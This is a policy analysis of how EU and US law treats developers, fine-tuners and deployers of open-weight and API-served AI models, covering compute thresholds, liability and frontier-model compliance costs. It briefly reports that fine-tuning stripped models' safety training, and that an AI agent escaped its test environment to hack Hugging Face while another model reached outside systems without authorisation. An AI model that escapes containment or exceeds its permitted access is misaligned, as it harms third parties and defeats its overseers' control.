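- A startup fine-tunes the model on legal documents with 10^21 operations. This is one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the startup does not become a provider.
- A large company continues the training with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It is over the line and becomes the provider of the modified model. Its documentation need cover only the changes and the new training data.

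Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original developer used. According to Freshfields, another law firm, modifiers who can't estimate it must set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. In the example, that would lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model without systemic risk that took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the threshold would fall from 2 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, 60 times lower. A releaser can spare downstream developers this problem by publishing the amount of computing power it used, but the open-source exemption doesn't require it to.

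The rule protects small developers well. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses only modify existing models and that small changes should not trigger all the obligations. The EU threshold is also more generous than SB 1047's to developers who modify the largest models. For a model originally trained with 10^27 operations, the EU threshold is 33% of the original compute, while SB 1047's is 3%.

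However, the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Gomes points out that the riskiest modifications need almost no computing power. In one experiment Gomes cites, researchers broke an OpenAI model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, although a company that runs such a service can inspect the training examples and refuse them.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. Lowering the threshold wouldn't remove it, because the threshold would have to be low enough to cover every hobbyist, and a person who strips out safeguards to commit a crime is unlikely to submit documents to EU regulators. The original provider remains responsible for considering such changes before release, since the code requires it to test its safeguards against fine-tuning. If a modified model ends up in a product, the Act's rules on AI systems and EU product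 liability law may also apply.

### Relief for small firms

The code eases some requirements for small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff, and for somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. These firms may include less detail in the report on each model, and one board member, instead of a committee, can oversee the risks. The AI Office may help them arrange outside evaluations before and after release. According to the code's introduction, small firms may also be exempt from some reporting commitments.

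The code still has costly requirements. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations and having them done by people who have a PhD, have developed a recognised evaluation method or have three years of relevant experience. A signatory must also bring in independent evaluators before release unless it has searched and found none who are qualified.

Signatories of any size can skip the independent evaluations, and need not give evaluators access after release, if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or have reached the market before the code was published. The new model must not score materially higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must know the reference model in detail, including its weights. A small lab could therefore use another company's open-weight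 model as the reference, if enough other information about that model is available. It probably couldn't use a competitor's closed model, so open releases may make compliance easier for small labs.

The maximum fine is proportionally higher for small firms. It is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while a lab with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 1.5 times its turnover. The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a lab because fines have to be proportionate, but the lab's lawyers will still have to tell it about the maximum.

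### Who has signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories. They include API providers such as Anthropic, several developers that publish weights, among them Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Google and OpenAI, and small firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA, both French. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and the list includes no Chinese lab, although Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of the best-known open-weight models.

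The open-weight developers that signed the code evidently don't regard it as impossible to follow. Their signatures are weaker evidence about the monitoring duties, because the safety chapter matters only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. A small company with a modest model can sign without ever expecting to write an incident report.

There is little public evidence of how open-weight developers comply. The duty to publish a training summary is the easiest to check. The Apertus team already identifies its datasets, but other providers have evidently not published summaries, since the first enforcement letters addressed missing summaries, among other subjects.

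### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcement with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

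*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a training summary. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies when she announced the requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

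In October Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

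The first public dispute over monitoring thus concerns two companies that control their main models and can inspect their own records. No comparable case has yet shown what the AI Office expects of a developer whose only evidence is forum posts and news reports. Reports up to early December describe information requests rather than fines or recalls.

Draft EU rules on fines would add a cost for small labs. According to Rijo (2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*), a company under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. OpenAI already has such advisers, but a lab with 30 staff would have to hire them. The Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A small lab might therefore wait a long time to find out whether it will be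 fined.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, changed other parts of the AI Act. The Yicai article reports that the package postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2, 2028. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. None of these changes alters the duties on general-purpose models.

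Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A developer that published the weights of such a model mostly has to write the missing documents and, if the model poses systemic risk, open a channel for incident reports.

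## Liability for harm done by modified models

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so people harmed by a model have to sue for compensation. If a stranger modified the model first, the victims also have to work out whom to sue. That question matters a great deal in the United States, where the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the creators of AI should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself, does damage, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

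### Three companies and one injury

Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a general chat model. A software firm fine-tunes it to answer questions about medicines, and a pharmacy chain puts the firm's version in its app. The original model told people to ask a doctor before changing a dose. The firm's version usually doesn't, although nobody intended this. A customer follows its advice, takes twice the safe dose and ends up in hospital.

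**Negligence** means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The customer has a fairly simple case against the pharmacy, which chose to offer medical advice and could have tested the app on common questions. The software firm could have compared the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. The case against the lab is harder to make because the lab had no dealings with the pharmacy and may never have heard of either company.

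Much then depends on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened models' safety training. A lab that knows of such results can hardly call the accident unforeseeable. But it might still have taken reasonable care if it tested how well the model's safety training survived fine-tuning and warned developers to test their own versions.

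The lab could also argue that the fine-tuning was an **intervening act**, something another person did between the lab's conduct and the injury. An intervening act can end the first party's responsibility if it was extraordinary or unforeseeable, and a deliberate crime is more likely to do so than a mistake. But even a crime doesn't always end it. A gun shop that leaves pistols in an unlocked window can't avoid responsibility by blaming the thief, because the risk of theft is what made its conduct careless.

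**Strict product liability** makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. The customer has to show that the product was defective, and usually that the defect existed when it left the defendant. In many American states, proving a design defect also requires showing that a safer design was practical. It isn't settled whether AI is a product, though courts have begun to treat it as one. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim go ahead over a chatbot app that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. That case was about a finished app, and a file of weights that somebody else turns into an app is further from an ordinary product.

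New York's highest court ruled on liability for modified products long before AI. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastics moulding machine to suit its production, and a young worker's hand went through. The court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, even if the alteration was foreseeable, because it had sold a safe machine and didn't have to trace its products through every later owner. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a grocery store's meat grinder had lost its guard and a teenage employee lost a hand. The court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn people about using the machine without its guard.

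These cases would help the lab if its model gave cautious answers when published and the software firm removed that caution. They would help less if the original model already gave wrong doses and the fine-tuning exposed the error. Courts in some other states hold a manufacturer liable for alterations it should have foreseen, which would be worse for open-weight releasers because people routinely alter published models.

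If a court finds more than one company liable, it may let the customer collect the full damages from any one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares. This rule, joint and several liability, protects the customer if the software firm goes bankrupt, but a company with a small share of the blame can end up paying most of the damages.

### The same injury through an API

In another version of this case, the lab keeps the weights, so the software firm fine-tunes the model through the lab's service, and every question from the pharmacy's app passes through the lab's computers.

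The lab now has more chances to prevent the injury, so reasonable care requires more of it. It can inspect the training examples, test the fine-tuned version, and correct or withdraw the model after the first complaint. If it did nothing after complaints arrived, that inaction would be part of the customer's case. The lab would also find it harder to argue that the product had left its hands before the defect appeared. Its control isn't complete, though. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to follow harmful instructions, even though OpenAI inspected their data.

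A software firm that fine-tunes a model through an API may be less liable for resulting harm than one that has the weights. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer with the weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of its changes.

The lab also gets some protection from selling access. It can require the software firm by contract to cover certain losses, use its logs to show who caused the problem, and charge for the risk. An open-source licence normally disclaims the developer's liability, but the injured customer never agreed to that licence.

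Negligence law makes allowance for how a developer releases its model, because it doesn't require precautions the developer couldn't have taken. For an open-weight releaser, it applies mainly to the decision to publish the model and the state in which it was published. Strict liability makes less allowance, because even a careful releaser may have to pay for harm done by derivatives it can't control.

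### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into their own laws. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over a network, and the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that it will make compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software easier to get. Claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work, so a company that suffers a cyberattack would have to claim under another law.

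The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository doesn't in itself put it on the market. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and asks for nothing in return is probably exempt.

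Courts will have to decide whether the exclusion covers a company that gives its weights away to attract customers to a paid API, since it charges nothing for the weights but publishes them to support a business. The exclusion has no upper limit on a model's capability, unlike the AI Act's open-source exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk.

If the exclusion covers the lab in the example, the customer can still claim against a company that built the free model into a commercial product. That company is liable for defects in the model as well as its own mistakes. This makes sense for the pharmacy chain, which chose the model and earns money from the app, but it could ruin a small software firm that had no means of finding the flaw in the model.

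If the lab's release was commercial, the next question is whether the cause of the defect was within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. It can't use this defence for defects that come from software, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within its control. Control includes authorising or consenting to a modification, and being able to supply updates.

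An API provider clearly has control, so it remains liable for defects that develop later. An open-weight releaser's position depends on how courts read "authorises or consents". An open licence permits every modification in advance, so a claimant could argue that the lab consented to the fine-tuning. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of other software merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. By the same reasoning, a general permission to modify weights shouldn't count as consent to each derivative. If it did, the most permissive licences would carry the greatest liability risk for labs.

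A releaser can meet the duty to supply updates more easily than it can carry out a recall. Under the preamble, a manufacturer isn't responsible when an owner fails to install an update, so a releaser that publishes a corrected version has probably met that duty.

A company that *substantially modifies* a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. Under the directive, product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. Turning a chat model into a medicines adviser could qualify. The company that made the change would then be liable for the defect it introduced, but not for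 a defect in a part of the model that its changes hadn't affected.

This test depends on what changed, whereas the AI Act's one-third rule depends on how much computing power the change took. A fine-tune that uses little computing power could therefore make the software firm a manufacturer for civil claims, even though the AI Act puts no model-provider duties on it.

The wording on the initial risk assessment could let the software firm argue that its change wasn't substantial, if the lab's assessment said that firms would probably adapt the model for medical use. The firm would have no such argument if a less careful lab had left that prediction out. A court could avoid this odd result by requiring the assessment to have foreseen the particular change and its hazard, rather than medical uses in general.

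The directive also gives small labs some relief. A business that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover compensation from that firm. The injured person can still sue either of them, because no contract can remove that right.

### Bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in September 2025 with Josh Hawley, a Republican. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The claimant would have to show that the developer's failure was a sufficiently direct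 cause of the harm. Courts could sometimes infer a defect from the incident itself.

The bill also covers deployers, the businesses that use an AI system. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says deployers could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer was available and solvent. PolicyRisk adds that a deployer's major unauthorised change would limit the developer's strict liability.

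In the example, the pharmacy modified nothing, so it might be dropped from the case, leaving the customer to sue the software firm or the lab. The lab would want to rely on the limit for unauthorised changes, but this raises the same problem as consent in the EU directive. Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify the model, so the lab would have to persuade a court that "unauthorised" refers to the product's intended purpose and not to copyright permission. The software firm fits neither role neatly, since it altered the model but didn't run the app. If courts treated it as a developer, the customer could sue the company that caused the problem.

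Two other provisions would affect open-weight releasers differently from API providers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier conduct. An API provider could improve its model the day the bill became law, but a releaser could still be sued over copies it published years earlier. Foreign developers would also have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before deploying any AI system there. A Chinese lab without an agent could stop its own service, but Americans who had already downloaded its weights could keep using them.

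Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would be stricter. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers liable for harm from their agents even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue. Trahan released it as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service.

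For open-weight labs, the effect of such a law depends mainly on who counts as the agent's developer. Suppose a company builds a shopping agent from a model whose weights a lab has released, and the agent breaks into a shop's booking system. If only the company counts as the developer, the bill would have little effect on the lab. If the lab counts as one too, careful testing wouldn't protect it, and its liability would grow with every agent that strangers built from its model. An API provider would be liable on the same terms but could shut the agent down.

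A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy uses a standard closer to negligence. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities. For an open-weight releaser, this could mean leaving dangerous capabilities out of the model, as under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

These bills respond to a gap in the law. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable under current law. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes state bills that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others that would offer safe harbours.

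### Putting duties on the modifier

A victim can sue whoever modified a model only after the harm occurs. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined whether regulators should also impose safety duties on downstream developers beforehand.

Modification can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. Williams and colleagues discuss a set of techniques, most of which improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from a modified model, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that the modification caused the harm. An injured person who sued would have the same difficulty.

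They consider three approaches:

- Regulators could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by making them test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But there are thousands of them, from hobbyists to multinationals, and those who use an API may know too little about the original model to judge its risks.
- Regulators could make the original developer reduce the risks of later modification. This involves fewer and richer companies, but they can't predict every change, and they might forbid useful ones to be safe.
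- Governments could leave the rules alone, publish voluntary guidance and clarify how liability law applies. This burdens small firms least but might not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing duties on original developers whenever regulation comes. They would add targeted duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

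That order makes sense for an API, since the original developer can restrict fine-tuning and keep improving its checks. For published weights, as under SB 1047, the original developer would have to do everything before release. Direct duties on modifiers would reach the software firm in the example, which can be identified and located, but not an anonymous criminal.

### What happens when only one company has duties

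A duty on one company can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a mathematical game, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) later published their work. The game has an original developer and a specialist who adapts its model. In the simpler version, the companies choose only how safe to make it:

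1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for either company or both.
2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to a safety level *a*.
4. The specialist raises this to a final level *b*, or leaves it as it is.
5. They share the revenue, which rises with *b*.

Each company maximises its own profit and obeys the rules, and if either walks away, both earn nothing. Safety gets more expensive the more of it a company adds, because the cost is the square of the amount. With revenue and costs scaled to 1 and the revenue split equally, the developer earns *b*/2 − *a*², and the specialist earns *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². Solving the game under four sets of rules gives these results:

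| Minimum safety rule | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 for developer, 0.60 for specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.50, because any more would cost the company more than its half of the resulting revenue. A rule that requires only the specialist to ensure a minimum of 0.40 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer spends nothing on safety and earns more, because the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway, and the product's safety falls to 0.40. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and they proved that in every such game where both companies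 get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

A minimum of 0.60 for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist from dropping out and takes all the profit. When both companies have suitable minimums, the product is just as safe and both earn more than they would without rules. They couldn't achieve this by promising each other to try harder, because once the developer had built to 0.30, a specialist without a legal minimum would stop at 0.55. The developer would then earn 0.185, slightly less than if neither had promised anything.

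The study supports duties on both companies, but Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether legislators should use liability, audits or taxes.

Its assumptions fit an API provider with paying business customers much better than they fit a releaser of free weights. A releaser that gets no share of the revenue has no financial reason in this game to invest in safety, so a rule for specialists can't reduce its effort. Any care it takes comes from something outside the game, such as its reputation or the law. The game also doesn't let the specialist make the model less safe, so it doesn't cover people who remove safeguards. The result is a reason not to let commercial developers push all their responsibility onto customers, but it has little bearing on a university that publishes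 a model for free. The EU directive draws a similar distinction by excluding non-commercial open-source software.

### The case for making the original developer pay

Supporters of liability for the original developer usually start with its ability to pay. A fine-tuner may have few assets, and a criminal who misuses a model may never be found. The Institute for Law & AI warned US senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI and might leave victims without compensation. A company like OpenAI or Meta can pay claims that would bankrupt most of the firms that adapt its models.

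The original developer may also know most about the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contributed to the harm. A lab that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to look for dangers before release, which matters most if it plans to publish the weights.

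The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two model liability laws. Under the first, the *product liability model bill one pager* (2026), a frontier model's developer remains its manufacturer unless somebody else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". It would void contracts that push a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The second, the *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), would make frontier developers pay for any catastrophe their models cause, without proof of a defect. It would exempt startups, university researchers, deployers and users.

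The ban on one-sided contracts would protect the software firm and the pharmacy from an API provider with much greater bargaining power. But the word "unforeseeably" would disadvantage open-weight releasers. Everyone in the field now knows that people remove safeguards from published models, so a releaser could rarely call the removal unforeseeable, even when the person who modified the model was clearly to blame. The bill would be fairer if liability also depended on whether the original developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

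The argument that the lab should be liable because it has more money does not always hold, since a 30-person lab could easily be poorer than a pharmacy chain that uses its model. The argument that the lab knows more has similar limits, because the lab knows its training methods and test results but not how pharmacies advise their customers. Lawyers often try to place responsibility on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply. This is usually the lab for a general flaw in the weights, and the company that built or deployed the app for a bad medical app.

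Companies usually insure against costs they can't predict, but insurance works better for API providers than for labs that release their weights. Suppose claims are likely to cost $2 million a year. A provider with sales of $200 million could cover them by raising its prices by 1%. It could also show an insurer how many people use the model, and cut off the riskiest customers to lower its premium. A lab that gives its weights away has no price to raise, and an insurer can't count the copies or see what people do with them.

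A small releaser that can't get insurance has to keep the weights private or publish them uninsured. Supporters of strict liability might answer that an uninsurable release is too dangerous to allow. That is reasonable if insurers have studied the model and found a serious risk, but they may refuse simply because they have no data on how often published models cause harm.

Strict liability alone would do little for the victims of a small lab's model. If a lab with $20 million causes $500 million of damage, its victims can recover at most 4% of their losses from it. Liability also gives the lab no more reason to prevent a $500 million disaster than a $20 million one, since either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would compensate more of the victims, but it would also let insurers decide which small labs could publish their weights.

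## Fixed compliance costs and size thresholds: frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike liability, which costs a developer money when something goes wrong, audits, reports and registration cost money every year, however safe the model is. These fixed costs are hardest on small labs. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose such duties on developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. All three states protect small labs by sorting companies by size.

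### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

If complying with a rule costs a fixed amount *F* each year, a developer with annual revenue *R* spends *F*/*R* of its revenue on compliance. Halving the revenue doubles the share. The table shows this share for three hypothetical developers and a hypothetical cost of $1 million a year.

| Invented developer | Yearly revenue (*R*) | Share taken by *F* = $1 million |
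|---|---|---|
| Large API provider | $20 billion | 0.005% |
| Mid-sized open-weight releaser | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Small lab | $5 million | 20% |

The small lab loses a share 4,000 times as large as the API provider's, under a rule that treats them identically.

Few duties cost exactly the same for everyone. A company with more models has more to test, and one with more users has more incidents to investigate. If these variable costs are a fraction *v* of revenue, the total cost is *F* + *vR*, or *F*/*R* + *v* as a share of revenue. With *v* at 0.1%, the three developers spend 0.105%, 0.6% and 20.1% of revenue. The variable part adds the same 0.1% for each, so all the unevenness comes from *F*. The cost of writing a risk framework from scratch belongs mostly in *F*, and the cost of handling incidents mostly in *vR*.

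A revenue threshold caps the share of revenue a company can lose to a fixed compliance cost. If only companies with revenue above *T* have to comply, a fixed cost of *F* takes no more than *F*/*T* of any company's revenue. With *F* at $1 million, the cap is 1% for a threshold of $100 million and 0.2% for one of $500 million, both of which California's legislators tried.

### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

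The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU has enforced since May 2018, puts much the same duties on nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Economists have measured how it affected firms of different sizes.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though they lasted among advertising vendors. The small vendors lost business because of their customers' choices, which *F*/*R* leaves out. A hospital choosing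 an AI supplier might likewise prefer a big company that looks certain to comply.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of them to the GDPR and finds that the entry of new apps fell by half. But the law applied to nearly the whole store at once, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes there in 2018.

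In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Chen, Frey and Presidente compared firms in 61 countries by their exposure to the EU market, before and after 2018. Exposed firms' profits fell by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by nearly twice the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

These results support the claim that a neutral law can hurt small firms more than large ones, but they are a poor guide to how much an AI law would cost. The GDPR restricts what firms may do with data, so some of the lost profit came from lost business rather than paperwork. It also applies to millions of organisations, whereas the state laws on frontier AI apply to a handful. None of the studies compares open releases with closed ones.

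Published estimates of what AI rules cost are rougher. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated that a company making a high-risk AI system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system, if it had none, and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. For a lab with annual revenue of €5 million, the set-up alone would take 4% to 7% of that. The estimate concerns products such as recruitment software, whereas auditing a frontier developer requires scarcer experts.

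### Two lines that decide who is covered

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 share most of their wording. They apply to a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

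SB 53 originally had no revenue threshold. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September the threshold was $500 million, according to the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Legislators also responded to opponents by dropping a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

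New York moved in the same direction. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the state's bill originally covered models above 10^26 operations whose computing cost more than $100 million. SB 1047 used the same two tests. An amendment then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Earlier drafts also included audits and whistleblower protections, which MultiState says the final act omits.

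A lab like Arcee falls below both lines, so none of the three laws requires anything of it. At the price that SB 1047's thresholds imply, the $20 million it spent on its training run bought at most 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the compute line. If the price of computing fell fivefold, the same budget would reach 10^26 operations, and the laws could then apply to the lab. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), more models could cross the line over time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

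### What developers on each side of the revenue line must do

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has few duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. A model card containing this is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois forbid it to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers. An open-weight releaser can do all this without controlling any copies of its model, and most of what is required is information that a careful developer publishes anyway.

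A company above the size threshold must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The security section covers "unreleased model weights", so developers do not have to secure weights that are already public. A large developer must review the framework yearly, publish material changes within 30 days, and add summaries of its risk assessments to its transparency reports. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

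The laws differ mainly on deadlines, fees and audits:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration and fees, large developers only | None | Renewal every two years | Renewal every year |
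| Independent audit, large developers only | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

The fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that ignores the deadline for reporting an incident breaks the law, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for it. This protects small firms from ruinous fines but leaves the state with little power to make them report.

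A fixed maximum fine, like a fixed compliance cost, takes a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The fine therefore deters the largest companies least, though they may still comply to protect their reputations.

New York's fees could take the same share of revenue from every covered company or a larger share from the smaller ones. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the scheme, but sets no measure for dividing it. If the state divides the cost by revenue, each company pays the same percentage of its revenue. If it instead divides a hypothetical cost of $5 million a year equally among ten companies, each pays $500,000. That would be 0.1% of revenue for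 a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.0025% for one with $20 billion.

Because the three states' laws use similar wording, a company can use most of one framework in all of them, so its second and third sets of paperwork cost much less than its first. But Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, and New York expects the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail".

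### The Illinois audit

The audit is the most expensive fixed cost the laws impose. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five senators voted against it.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reads the company's unredacted documents, examines its internal controls, and reports whether the company has substantially complied. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking.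 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied, including whether it has followed its own framework. A company that promised little would have less to prove, but the framework is public, so a vague one would expose the company to criticism.

The form of release makes little difference to this work. An auditor can inspect a releaser's tests, decisions and staffing without finding any downloaded copies of the model. The record-keeping rule does fit open weights badly, because the company must keep the full report for as long as a model is "deployed" plus five years, and it's unclear when a downloadable model stops being deployed. But keeping the report indefinitely costs almost nothing.

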